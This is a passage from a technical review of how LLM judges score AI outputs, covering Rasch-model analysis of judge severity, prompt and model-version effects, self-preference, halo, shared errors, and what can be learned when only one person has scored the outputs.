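One comment, for example, described violence against disabled people. About 88% of the people and 88% of the LLMs agreed that it was violent, but 75% of the people and only 11% of the LLMs said it called for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that LLMs interpret the most severe questions more literally.

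A second analysis estimated how each LLM's severity changed with the group that a comment targeted. Of the 126 terms, 82 were significant. All nine LLMs flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and they generally flagged comments about gay people less readily. The proportion of significant terms was higher than in the first analysis, but each term rested on between about 530 and 8,000 answers, compared with at most 70 in the first, so much smaller effects could reach significance. The higher proportion therefore doesn't mean that a comment's content affects severity more than the question does.

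These terms also don't show whether the LLMs or the human annotators were biased. The reference values came from the annotators' answers, so if the annotators had underrated hostility towards Muslims, an accurate LLM would have appeared too ready to flag it.

### Prompts and rubrics

Reversing the order of the ten questions made four of the nine LLMs significantly more severe. These four also had the lowest scores on a general capability index. For GPT-OSS 120B, the most affected, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by nearly half (0.61 logits). The reversed prompt also left out an example of dehumanization from the original, so order was not the only difference. In another test, putting each question in a separate prompt changed MiniMax M2.5's severity by 0.63 logits but did not change Claude Opus 4.6's.

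Sunkavalli reworded the essay rubrics and checked whether the judges kept the same order of severity. Kendall's rank correlation between the two orders was 0.89 for the Portuguese rubric and 0.56 for the English one, which means that 3 and 12 of the 55 pairs of judges switched order. Small shifts in severity could have caused many of the English switches, because nine of the 11 judges had been within 7% of the scoring range of each other on the essay set for which Sunkavalli gives the spread under both wordings. On that set, the gap between the most lenient and most severe judges also changed fairly little, from 33% of the range to 26%.

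Changing the structure of the rubric had larger effects. When Sunkavalli asked the judges for one overall score instead of five separate ones on 125 of the Portuguese essays, severity shifted by −0.79 to 0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the judge, or roughly −140 to 75 points out of 1,000. The essay topic mattered much less: under a fixed rubric, judges' severities varied from topic to topic with a standard deviation of about 16 points, while their overall severities differed with a standard deviation of 64 points. One severity per judge is therefore a reasonable summary for similar work scored with the same prompt.

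A study of medical advice shows how much judges' relative leniency can change with the scoring procedure. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, Baek, Hur and Kim (2026) had four open-weight LLMs write treatment recommendations for 16 invented patients with type 2 diabetes. The same four LLMs then scored all the recommendations under two procedures. In one, the judge chose a number from 0 to 100 for each of seven clinical questions. In the other, the judge used a rubric written for that patient to score each required element 0, 1 or 2, and the researchers converted these scores to the 0 to 100 scale.

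With the patient's rubric, average scores fell by 22 points when Nemotron was the judge and by 46 when Gemma-4 was. The difference between these drops is an interaction between judge and procedure. An equal drop for all four judges would have shown only that the rubric made high scores harder to earn. Without the rubric, Gemma-4 scored the recommendations 11.5 to 14.7 points higher than Qwen-3.5 did, depending on the clinical question. With the rubric, the difference ranged from −7.1 to 1.1 points. An evaluator who measured Gemma-4's leniency without the rubric and subtracted it from the rubric-based scores would make Gemma-4 look far too severe.

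The rubric and the response format changed together, so the experiment can't show which caused the shifts. Under the new procedure, the standard deviation between repeated runs rose from 5.7 to 12.6 points for Nemotron but stayed at about 3 for Gemma-4.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested much smaller changes. They gave seven judges an original prompt and three variants, which contained typing errors, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. For each judge and criterion, they treated the four prompts as test items that measure the same quality and fitted a *graded response model*:

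$$P(x_{nv} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_v(\theta_n-b_{vk})}}$$

Here $x_{nv}$ is the score of output $n$ under prompt $v$, $a_v$ is how sharply scores under that prompt respond to quality, and $b_{vk}$ is the quality at which the probability of scoring at least $k$ is one half. Unlike the Rasch model, the graded response model uses the probability of scoring at least $k$ and lets $a_v$ differ between prompts.

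To measure consistency, Choi and colleagues calculated how much estimated quality varied among outputs that had received the same score, then compared this spread across the four prompts. A judge passed on a criterion if the spread had a coefficient of variation of at most 0.10 and the quality estimates had a reliability of at least 0.70. No judge passed on every criterion. On news summaries, GPT-4o passed on relevance, consistency and fluency but failed on coherence.

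More detailed instructions often helped. For the naturalness of dialogue, they reduced GPT-4o's coefficient from 0.28 to 0.10, and also asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it further to 0.01. But step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o-mini's coefficient on the same criterion from 0.21 to 0.47.

A judge can pass this consistency test and still be more lenient under one prompt wording than another. If a prompt variant lowered every score by one point, outputs that shared a score before would still share one, so the spread would be unchanged and the coefficient would be 0. The shift would appear only in the thresholds $b_{vk}$.

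### New versions of the same model

Sunkavalli's five comparisons between model versions show that upgrades affect scores unpredictably. The table gives the change in average score for the same Portuguese essays under the same rubric.

| Older model | Newer model | Change, out of 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
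| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The two Sonnet upgrades changed leniency in opposite directions, so the effect of one upgrade doesn't predict the effect of the next. If a school had replaced Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 as its grader between two terms, its students would have appeared to decline by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. All the models ran on one company's cloud service, and the study can't separate changes in the models from changes in the software that served them.

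Weighted kappa, which measures agreement with human scores, clearly changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that upgrades would change severity and leave agreement about the same. Rescoring a fixed set of essays is still a better check than watching kappa, because it shows the direction and size of the shift in severity. In simulations, scoring the same 20 essays with both versions of the judge detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. These checks need no human scores, since they compare a judge only with its own earlier version.

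When a provider announces an upgrade to a judge, an evaluator can treat the new version as a separate rater and link it to the old one through outputs that both have scored. A provider may also change a model without changing its name, and only regular rescoring of the same outputs would reveal that.

### A judge's own outputs

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher than equally good outputs from other systems. Comparing a judge's average score for its own outputs with its average for the rest doesn't isolate self-preference, because a strong model that judges accurately will also score its own outputs higher. Baek and colleagues used this comparison. Without the patient's rubric, Gemma-4 scored its own recommendations 0.9 points higher than the others, and with the rubric it scored them 4.4 points lower. But the panel as a whole also scored Gemma-4's recommendations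 lower than Qwen-3.5's when using the rubric, so Gemma-4 may just have been scoring weaker work accurately.

To separate self-preference from quality, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores as a reference. Nine LLMs answered 596 prompts and scored all 5,364 answers, and three trained people also scored each answer on every criterion. The researchers then fitted a regression, which can be written as

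$$\tilde S_{nij} = a + \delta_j + b_j S_{ni} + \gamma_j\,\text{own}_{nj} + \lambda_f\,\text{family}_{nj} + \eta_i + \varepsilon_{nij}$$

In this equation, $\tilde S_{nij}$ is judge $j$'s score for output $n$ on criterion $i$, and $S_{ni}$ is the average human score. The coefficient $\delta_j$ measures the judge's general leniency, and $b_j$ measures how closely the judge follows the human scores. The variable $\text{own}_{nj}$ equals 1 if the judge wrote the output, so $\gamma_j$ measures self-preference. Similarly, $\text{family}_{nj}$ equals 1 if another model from the judge's family $f$ wrote it, such as an older Claude model when Claude is the judge. The remaining terms are a constant, an adjustment for the criterion and random error.

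The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own outputs higher than the human scores predicted, while Llama 3 8B scored its own lower. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. These effects were small, but so were the differences between the systems. Most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1, and the 0.02 gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as large as the self-preference. All nine models are now old, so the method is more useful than the estimates.

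The method depends on precise human scores. Suppose a judge has no self-preference and measures quality perfectly, and its own outputs are 0.10 better than the others. If half the variance in the human scores within each group of outputs is random error, the regression will estimate $b_j$ at 0.5 instead of 1. Only 0.05 of the gap then counts as quality, and the remaining 0.05 counts as self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variable human scores can inflate their estimates. All three of their annotators gave the same score 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, averaged only 0.28. Alpha can be low despite frequent agreement when most scores are the same.

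Repeating the analysis with scores from another family of LLMs as the reference gave similar results, so peculiarities of the human scores are less likely to be the cause. A preference that the LLM families share could still be the cause, because the reference scores would reflect it too.

Using a panel of judges reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it. Suppose four judges each add 0.4 logits to the outputs of their own system, and all four score everything. Each of the four systems gains about 0.1 logits, and these gains cancel when the four are compared with each other. But a fifth system with no judge on the panel ends up about 0.1 logits behind. Adding a second judge from one of the four model families would give that family a further advantage if its judges also favour each other's outputs.

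### Halo

In many evaluations, a judge scores several criteria in one call. *Halo* is the effect of a rater's overall impression on scores that should be separate, for instance when a judge likes an essay's argument and so scores its grammar higher. Analysts look for halo in the residuals, the differences between the actual scores and the Rasch model's predictions. Halo can make a judge's residuals correlate across criteria, so that they tend to be all high or all low for the same essay.

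In Sunkavalli's first comparison, LLM judges appeared to have more halo than trained people. The judges' residuals on the Portuguese essays had an average correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.15 for people who had scored two sets of English essays. But the human correlations ranged from 0.00 to 0.07 for one set and were 0.26 for the other, and the judges and people scored different essays, in different languages, on different criteria.

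Sunkavalli then had 11 judges score the same English essays on the same criteria as the two human scorers, and fitted one model to all the scores in each set. The median judge's correlation was now 0.19 on the first set, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the human scorers, and 0.37 on the second, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. No judge showed more halo than the more affected human scorer on either set, which reversed the original result.

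The human scores hadn't changed, but their estimated halo had risen sharply, probably because LLM judges had been added to the model. When only two people are in the analysis, each person's impression of an essay strongly influences its estimated quality, so little of that impression remains in the residuals. When 11 LLM judges are added, they largely determine the quality estimate. A person who likes an essay more than the judges do will then have positive residuals on every criterion, even if the essay really is better in every respect. The second comparison is fairer because the essays and criteria match, but it probably makes the people look worse than they are. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved.

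The evidence for a remedy is better. When six of the cheaper judges scored each criterion in a separate call, their median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. Separate calls cost more and may also change the judge's severity, because they change the prompt.

### Errors that raters share

Halo violates the model's assumption that scores are independent, a problem called *local dependence*. Repeated calls to one judge cause the same problem, because a judge that misreads an output once will often misread it again.

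Sunkavalli's variance figures show how much this can overstate precision. After removing general severity, a single judge's consistent disagreement with the panel about a particular Portuguese essay has a standard deviation of about 59 points. Random variation between calls adds about 43 points, for a combined error of 73 points. Averaging 30 calls removes nearly all the random variation but none of the consistent disagreement, so the error is still about 59 points. A model that counted the calls as 30 independent raters would estimate the error at $73/\sqrt{30}$, or 13 points.

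Using different judges helps only to the extent that their errors differ. If the errors of $J$ judges have an average correlation of $r$, the panel is as informative as

$$\frac{J}{1+(J-1)r}$$

independent judges. With 12 judges and a correlation of 0.3, this is only 2.8, and no number of further judges with the same correlation could raise it above 3.3. The family preferences that Spiliopoulou and colleagues found suggest that related models have similar tastes. This is indirect evidence, though, because it comes from how judges treat related systems, not from comparing two related judges' errors on the same outputs. The possibility matters for panels like Sunkavalli's, in which six of the 12 judges were versions of Claude. If those six share a taste, the estimates of quality will lean towards it, and the other judges will appear to be the ones who deviate.

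High reliability therefore does not rule out shared errors. In Choi and colleagues' tests on AI-generated images, the judges' quality estimates had reliabilities between 0.80 and 0.96, yet their scores had almost no correlation with human scores. The statistical model treated four nearly identical prompts as separate items, so a judge that gave consistent scores across them appeared to measure quality well.

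*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, the study in which 17 small LLM judges scored AI summaries, looked for shared patterns in the residuals. For each summary and criterion, it measured the average distance between the actual scores and the Rasch model's predictions, which it calls *residual hardness*. The rank correlation between human and LLM values was only 0.09 for hardness, compared with 0.37 for quality. The correlation for hardness was still 0.09 between the larger judges and the human experts, even though these two groups agreed much better on quality.

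The LLM judges' scores were hardest to predict on consistency, which requires checking the summary against the article, while the human raters' scores were hardest to predict on coherence. On consistency, the study classed 75% of summaries as hard for the judges and 51% as hard for the people. On coherence, it classed 35% as hard for the judges and 57% as hard for the people. Letting each rater's severity differ between criteria raised the correlation between hardness for the judges and hardness for the people only to 0.12, so the mismatch isn't mainly due to some raters being stricter on particular criteria.

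These correlations probably exaggerate the mismatch. Each human value averages only eight ratings, or three in the comparison with experts, and random error in those values lowers any correlation. Residual hardness is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. The model gives each summary one quality estimate for all four criteria, so a well-written summary with a false claim can have large residuals on consistency even if every rater notices the error.

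For the people, large residuals mostly marked summaries they disagreed about, with rank correlations between hardness and agreement of −0.83 to −0.87. For the LLM judges, the correlations were weaker, at −0.37 to −0.62. This suggests that the judges more often departed from the Rasch model's predictions together. Shared errors would produce this pattern, but so would summaries with one obvious weakness.

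### What a fixed model can expose

Defenders of the Rasch approach would reply that a fixed model is useful because it exposes such departures. A result from Sachdeva and Boudol supports this well. On the question about violence, the LLMs agreed with each other fairly closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76), but the thresholds between the five answers were out of order, which means the LLMs were not using the answers as successive steps on a scale. Someone who checked only agreement would have missed this problem.

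The argument is strongest for departures specific to one judge, such as unusual strictness on one criterion or generosity towards one system. The additive model provides a clear baseline for detecting these departures. Adding an interaction term doesn't have to hide them either, since it measures their size.

The argument is much weaker for shared errors, which barely affect the fit. Local dependence can make the fit look better than it should because it lowers infit, and analysts tend to worry more about erratic raters than predictable ones. The halo results also show that a diagnosis can depend on which other raters are in the analysis. A good fit shows that the judges are consistent with one another, but checking whether they are right requires scores from outside the panel.

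## What can be learned when only one person has scored the outputs?

If one person and several LLM judges have scored some of the same outputs, an evaluator can estimate how lenient each judge is compared with that person. The scores don't show whether the person is a typical scorer, so a judge may look lenient only because the person is severe.

### One missing number

In the many-facet model, the person is another rater, with severity $\alpha_H$. We can estimate the difference $\alpha_j - \alpha_H$ from the number of outputs that only judge $j$ passes and the number that only the person passes, whatever the quality of the outputs. This difference is *identified*, meaning that only one value would fit unlimited data from the same design. The person's own severity is not identified, because adding the same constant to every rater's severity and every output's quality leaves the model's predictions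 unchanged.

Suppose an analyst sets the person's severity to 0 and then estimates judge A at −0.9, judge B at 0.3 and the mean quality of the outputs at 0.4. Adding 0.6 to all four numbers gives a second solution. In the table, 0 is the severity of a typical qualified person, and the single pass-or-fail criterion has a difficulty of 0.

| | First solution | Second solution |
|---|---|---|
| Person's severity | 0 | 0.6 |
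| Judge A's severity | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| Judge B's severity | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Mean quality | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Chance that the person passes an output of mean quality | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Chance that judge A passes it | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Chance that judge B passes it | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Chance that a typical person would pass it | 0.60 | 0.73 |

In the first solution, the person is typical and judge A is very lenient. In the second, the person is severe, A is fairly close to the human standard, and B is far too strict. Both solutions predict the same value for every score in the data and differ only in the scores they predict other people would have given, as the last row shows.

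If $m$ is the average severity of the people who might have done the scoring, a judge's severity relative to a typical person is

$$\alpha_j - m = (\alpha_j - \alpha_H) + (\alpha_H - m)$$

The data determine the first bracket but not the second. The second bracket is the same for every judge, so it can't change the judges' order or the gaps between them. It also shifts the quality of all outputs equally, so comparisons between systems don't change. It matters when an evaluator asks whether a judge is lenient by human standards, or what share of a system's outputs people in general would accept.

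Even among trained raters, the second bracket can be large. In Eckes's analysis of TestDaF in the Council of Europe chapter, the severity of the 18 raters ranged from −2.24 to 2.40 logits, on a scale where zero is the raters' average. A judge of exactly average severity would look 2.40 logits too lenient if the most severe rater were the only human scorer, and 2.24 logits too severe if the most lenient rater were.

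A judge that agrees closely with the one person may also share that person's severity. Raters 13 and 16 in the TestDaF data gave the same level to 12 of the 20 essays they shared, and their weighted kappa of 0.67 tied for the highest among the 14 pairs that Eckes compared. They were also the two most severe raters in the group. An evaluator who had only Rater 13's scores would have considered a judge that behaved like Rater 16 accurate. An evaluator who rewrites a prompt until the judge agrees with one person also gives the judge that person's severity.

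Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls this difficulty "the problem of one". The paper uses generalizability theory, which divides the variance in scores among sources such as examinees, prompts and raters. When a study includes only one prompt or one rater, the effects of that prompt or rater can't be separated from other effects. Brennan stresses that larger samples and repeated studies don't help if they have the same gap in their design. In the example, a thousand more outputs would give a more precise estimate of the 0.9-logit difference between judge A and the person, but the analyst could still add 0.6, or any other number, to everything.

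### Four ways to use one person's time

People score slowly, so the person may score only some of the outputs. *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring* explains that linked raters don't all have to score everything. The choice of outputs still affects which comparisons the person's scores can support. If several judges have scored every output from several systems on the same criteria, their scores are enough to compare the judges with each other, and to compare the systems as scored by the judges, whichever outputs the person scores. The table shows what the person's scores add under four plans.

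| Outputs that the person scores | Judge compared with person | Systems compared by the person's standard |
|---|---|---|
| All | Yes, for each system | Yes |
| A random subset | Yes, less precisely | Yes, less precisely |
| Those on which the judges disagreed | Only if the model holds | Only if the model holds |
| Those from one system | For that system only | No |

If the person scores everything, the evaluator can compare the systems using the person's scores alone, since the person's severity affects every system's scores. The evaluator can also measure how much more lenient or severe each judge is than the person for each system and criterion.

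If the person scores only a random subset of the outputs, the same comparisons are possible but with larger errors. Suppose judge A and the person would disagree on 280 outputs if the person scored them all. The standard error of the 0.9-logit difference between them would then be about 0.13, compared with about 0.30 if the person scored a random fifth. Sampling from each system separately ensures that every system is included. Random selection also helps somewhat if the Rasch model is wrong, because the average gap between a judge's scores and the person's in the subset is an unbiased estimate of the average gap in the full set, whether or not severity is additive.

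Having the person score only the outputs on which the judges disagreed is a reasonable way to settle individual cases but a poor way to measure severity. Evaluators often prefer to do this because these outputs seem most in need of a human opinion. Suppose all outputs have quality 0.4, the severities are those from the first solution, and the person sees only outputs that one judge passed and the other failed. Judge B fails 48% of all outputs but 77% of these. If the analyst compares each judge with the person by counting disagreements on these outputs alone, judge B appears 1.6 logits more severe than the person instead of 0.3, and judge A appears 0.8 logits more lenient instead of 0.9.

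The analyst can correct this by fitting the model to all the scores, including the judges' scores for outputs the person never saw. The selection then depends only on scores that are in the analysis. The correction still depends on how well the model fits, though, and the model is most likely to fail on disputed outputs. Judges may disagree about an output because it has an unusual feature that the person also treats unusually.

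Having the person score only disputed outputs also shrinks the differences between systems in the person's scores. Suppose half of system X's outputs have quality 3 and half have quality 0, while half of system Y's have quality 0 and half have quality −3. A person of severity 0 who scored every output would pass 73% of X's and 27% of Y's. Judges A and B seldom disagree about the very good or very bad outputs, so most disputed outputs have quality 0 whichever system wrote them. Among the disputed outputs, the person would pass 56% of X's and 41% of Y's.

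A more serious problem is that the person never sees errors that all the judges make. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes an authority bias in which LLMs may favour answers with citations even when the citations are fabricated. If all the judges pass such an answer, nobody sends it to the person, because the judges don't disagree about it.

If the person scores outputs from only one system, the evaluator learns how lenient each judge is towards that system. Applying the result to other systems assumes that the judge is equally lenient towards all of them. Suppose judge A is 0.9 logits more lenient than the person on system X, but only 0.4 on system Y. If the evaluator has the person's scores only for X and subtracts 0.9 logits from A's estimates for both systems, Y will look 0.5 logits worse than it is by the person's standard. The evaluator could not detect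 this error from the data, because the person never scored Y.

If the judges haven't scored the system that the person scored, the data fall into two disconnected parts, and even the difference between a judge and the person is unknown. One remedy in Winsteps' *Nested facet designs* is to assume that separate groups of examinees are equally able on average. Here, that would mean assuming the two systems are equally good, which an evaluator can't do when trying to find out which is better.

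### A judge's bias or the person's?

Even when the person has scored every output, we can't tell from the scores whether a judge favours a system or the person dislikes it. Suppose the judges' scores differ from the person's as follows.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A compared with the person | 1.2 logits more lenient | 0.6 logits more lenient |
| Judge B compared with the person | Equally severe | 0.6 logits more severe |

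Both judges are 0.6 logits kinder to X than to Y, compared with the person. They might share a preference for X's style, or the person might dislike it. In the notation for interactions, with $\mu_{sj}$ as judge $j$'s extra severity towards system $s$ and $\mu_{sH}$ as the person's, the data determine only

$$(\mu_{Xj} - \mu_{Yj}) - (\mu_{XH} - \mu_{YH})$$

and the same value can come from either bracket. If only judge A showed the difference, A would be the likelier source, because otherwise B and the person would have to share the same bias in the opposite direction.

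Some tests for self-preference, such as the regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, use human scores as the measure of quality. With only one human scorer, such a test would count that person's dislike of a judge's outputs as part of the judge's preference for them. High overall agreement between the judge and people gives little reassurance, because *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) warns that a judge's bias towards its own outputs could still distort comparisons between models.

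Hiding the system's name from the human scorer reduces prejudice about the name, but the scorer can still prefer one model's style. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three volunteers scored a sample of work that people had produced with AI models. The volunteers didn't know which model had been used or what scores the judge had given. The researchers then compared the average judge score with the average human score separately for GPT and Claude models. With three scorers, an evaluator can also check whether the gap between the judge's scores and the human's is similar for each person. If the gap appears for only one person, that person's taste is the likely cause.

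### The person's errors

An evaluator with one human scorer often treats that person's scores as correct and counts every disagreement as the judge's error, even when the scorer made the mistake. Brennan criticises the opposite habit in research on automated essay scoring, where comparisons often allow for differences between human raters but treat the scoring program as free of error.

The person's error on an output can be a slip or a reaction that other people wouldn't share. Either way, the score combines the error with the output's quality. In Brennan's invented figures for an essay test, real differences between examinees have a variance of 0.25, and raters' particular reactions to particular examinees add 0.04. In a study with one rater, all 0.29 would appear to be real differences between examinees, because the rater's reaction to each examinee stays the same from one essay to the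 next.

Real reactions can be much larger. The two trained scorers of the English essays that Sunkavalli used had correlations of 0.62 to 0.77, which suggests that roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the variance in one person's scores isn't shared with the other. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) had several people score bias on a five-point scale for 259 questions. Their scores for the same question had an average standard deviation of 0.8 points, which could not have been calculated with only one person per question.

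For the same reason, one person's scores can't be used to estimate how much people differ in severity. Eckes's test of whether the 18 TestDaF raters were equally severe has 17 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of raters, so with one rater it would have none. The standard error that the software reports for a judge's severity relative to the person shows how precisely the scores measure the difference between those two, not how much that difference would vary with another person.

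### Why more judges don't help

Adding LLM judges allows more comparisons between judges but doesn't show how the one human scorer compares with other people. Adding them can also make the human scorer look like the faulty rater.

One cause is the choice of zero point. If the analyst centres the severities at zero, the person and judges A and B from the first solution move to 0.2, −0.7 and 0.5. If the evaluator then adds eight judges exactly as lenient as A, the average severity falls, and re-centring moves the person to 0.71 and A to −0.19. The person now looks severe and A looks nearly average, although only the panel has changed and A is still 0.9 logits more lenient than the person.

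Judges also outvote the person about the quality of particular outputs. Suppose the judges all read an output the same way, and the person scores it $d$ points lower than they do, after adjusting for severity. If the quality estimate is roughly an average over $J$ judges and the person, the differences between the actual and expected scores are

$$\text{person: } -\frac{J}{J+1}\,d \qquad\qquad \text{each judge: } +\frac{1}{J+1}\,d$$

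If one judge scores an output 2 points higher than the person does, the person is 1 point below expectation and the judge 1 point above, so the model treats them alike. If 11 judges all score it 2 points higher, the person is 1.83 points below expectation and each judge only 0.17 above. Fit statistics use squared differences, and the person's squared difference is 121 times as large as each judge's. If this happens often, the person's infit will rise and the judges' will fall.

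An analyst who follows the usual rules might then drop the person as too erratic, which would be a mistake if the judges share an error. If every judge overrates long answers and the person doesn't, the person's accurate scores for those answers will look unexpectedly low. *Detecting Rater Effects with a Multi-Faceted Rating Scale Model* (1997) describes Rasch analysis as examining raters within a "normative framework", meaning that it compares each rater with the group. Misfit shows that a rater is unusual in that group, and here 11 of the 12 raters are judges. The same effect probably explains why human scorers in Sunkavalli's results appeared to have more halo once LLM judges joined the analysis.

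Researchers with many human scorers can prevent this by fitting separate models to the human and LLM scores, as in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, or by fixing quality and difficulty at the values estimated from the human scores, as Sachdeva and Boudol did.

Neither method works well with one person. If the analyst fixes each output's quality using that person's scores alone, the person's errors become part of the definition of quality. The person will seem to fit the model perfectly, and every disagreement will be counted as the judges' error. With a single pass-or-fail criterion, the quality estimates wouldn't be finite under maximum likelihood, because every output would have an extreme score. The analyst must either let the judges' scores outweigh the person's or treat the person as infallible, and can't tell from the scores which choice is closer to the truth.

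### The Portuguese essays

Sunkavalli's Portuguese essays have this limitation. Students had submitted these practice essays to public correction websites, and *Essay-BR* (Marinho, Anchiêta and Moura, 2022) describes the graders as professionals who followed the criteria of the ENEM exam. The data set contains one set of human scores per essay and doesn't identify the grader, so Sunkavalli couldn't estimate any grader's severity or check whether different graders would have agreed.

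The human scores probably came from many people, so their average depends less on one person's severity than it would with a single grader. But with many graders, a weak essay scored by a lenient grader can get the same score as a better essay scored by a severe one, and nobody can tell these cases apart. Sunkavalli therefore used the human scores to set the zero point and did not interpret how well they fitted the model.

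To test how much the conclusions depend on that choice, Sunkavalli measured severity again with the judges' average as the zero point. The order of the judges and the 219-point spread between the most lenient and the most severe had to stay the same, and did, because changing the zero point subtracts the same number from every judge. The findings about differences between judges therefore don't depend on the human graders, but the check provides no evidence that the graders' standard was right.

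Moving the zero point from the human average to the judges' average does change how each judge is described. The judges' average is about 88 points lower, so each judge's difference from the zero point rises by about 88 points.

| Judge | Compared with the human scores | Compared with the judges' average |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | +118 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | +65 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | +48 |
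| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | −59 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | −60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | −101 |

Only one of the 12 judges is lenient compared with the human scores, but six are lenient and six severe compared with the judges' average. If the websites' graders were 88 points more generous than official ENEM examiners would have been, the six-six split would also hold by the official standard. The data can't rule this out.

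Results about pass marks depend on the human standard in the same way. Sunkavalli found that with a pass mark of 600 points, 56% of all the essays passed according to the websites' graders but failed according to Nova Lite. Determining whether those essays deserved to pass would require evidence about the graders.

### Does severity change with quality?

So far, the missing number has been a constant. Sunkavalli also looked at whether the judges' severity changed with essay quality, by dividing the Portuguese essays into fifths by human score. The judges averaged 62 points above the human scores on the weakest fifth and 216 points below them on the strongest. They seem to have compressed the scale relative to the human scores.

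A constant severity in logits can't explain this, because it would make the judge either severe throughout or lenient throughout. Regression to the mean can explain at least part of it. Some of the essays with the highest human scores got them through a generous grader or a slip, and any independent rater will tend to score those essays lower. Some of the essays with the lowest human scores got them through bad luck, and another rater will tend to score those higher.

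The size of this effect depends on how reliable the human scores are. Let $\rho$ be the share of their variance that reflects real quality, and $\bar h$ their mean. Suppose a judge follows real quality exactly, except that it is always $s$ points too severe. Under the usual linear approximation, the average gap between the judge's score and a human score of $h$ is

$$-s - (1-\rho)(h - \bar h)$$

The gap becomes more negative as $h$ rises, although the judge treats all essays alike. The human scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points, so the strongest fifth should average about 250 points above the mean and the weakest fifth about 250 below. If $\rho$ were 0.7, within the range of correlations between the two English scorers, regression to the mean would raise the gap by about 75 points for the weakest fifth and lower it by the same amount for the strongest. With an average severity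 of 88 points, the gaps would be about −13 and −163, respectively.

The difference between those two gaps is 150 points, a little over half of the 278 that Sunkavalli found. The rest would be real compression. But if $\rho$ were 0.45, regression to the mean would produce nearly all 278 points. One human score per essay is not enough to estimate $\rho$, so these data can't show how much of the compression is real. Sunkavalli treats +62 and −216 as upper bounds.

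Which scores look compressed also depends on which scores the researcher uses to form the groups. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* grouped its questions by the judge's bias scores, and the human scores looked compressed. People gave higher scores than the judge where the judge's scores were low, and slightly lower scores where the judge's were high. Errors in the judge's scores would produce this pattern even if people and the judge used the scale the same way.

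A second human scorer allows a better test. On the four sets of English essays, Sunkavalli grouped the essays by the first scorer's scores, then measured the judges' severity against the second scorer's. An essay that the first scorer overrated could still be in the top group. But the second scorer's errors did not affect the grouping, so they should average out within each group.

On two sets, all 11 judges became more severe as quality rose, with median slopes of −0.72 points on a scale with a range of 5 and −3.28 on one with a range of 12. The third set showed no such compression. On the fourth, which contained long narrative essays, the pattern reversed, with a median slope of +2.04 on a range of 25. Some judges do change in severity with quality, but the direction depends on the task, so an evaluator can't assume that a new task will show compression.

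If judges really compressed their scores, strong and weak AI systems would look more alike than they are, and no single correction for a judge's leniency would fix that. But when only one person has scored the outputs, grouping them by that person's scores will usually make the judges' scores look compressed, whether or not they are.

### One person's standard or a group's

Using several human scorers would not determine absolute severity either. With ten people, an analyst could still add 0.6 to the severity of every person and judge and to the quality of every output without changing any prediction. Severities are usually centred, as in *Measuring the Impact of Judge Severity*, so a severity of zero means only average among the raters in the analysis. Correcting for a whole group that is too harsh or too lenient requires outside information, such as the benchmark ratings that Eckes suggests.

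A group of scorers replaces one person's standard with a shared one. This is a large improvement because the group's average depends less on any one member, and the differences between members show how far another group of similar people might have disagreed. But people can share errors. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* lists authority bias and a tendency to overlook misinformation among the biases of human annotators. If all ten people are impressed by fabricated citations, they will agree with each other, and the analysis will rate them as reliable.

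Whether one person is enough depends on whose standard the evaluator wants to apply. In generalizability theory, raters are a *fixed* facet if they are the only ones of interest and a *random* facet if they stand for a larger group. Suppose a hospital's chief pharmacist has to approve every answer a system gives patients. The pharmacist's standard is the one that counts, so a judge 0.9 logits more lenient than the pharmacist is too lenient for that hospital. If the evaluator instead wants to know whether pharmacists in general would approve the answers, the same scores come from a sample of one, and the judge may be close to the standard most pharmacists would apply.

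## What can stand in for a second human scorer?

An evaluator with one human scorer doesn't know $\alpha_H - m$, the gap between that person's severity and the average severity of the people who might have done the scoring. Having the same person score everything again doesn't help estimate this gap. The evaluator can make the gap irrelevant by adopting the person's standard, estimate it with outside information, or carry it through the analysis as an unknown.

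### Declaring the person the standard

The simplest remedy is to fix the human scorer's severity at zero and report each judge's severity relative to it. For example, *Judging the Judges*, a Rasch study of scores for student writing, reports that an LLM matched the human expert's overall severity. One expert's scores are enough to support that comparison, but not to show that the LLM is as severe as experts in general.

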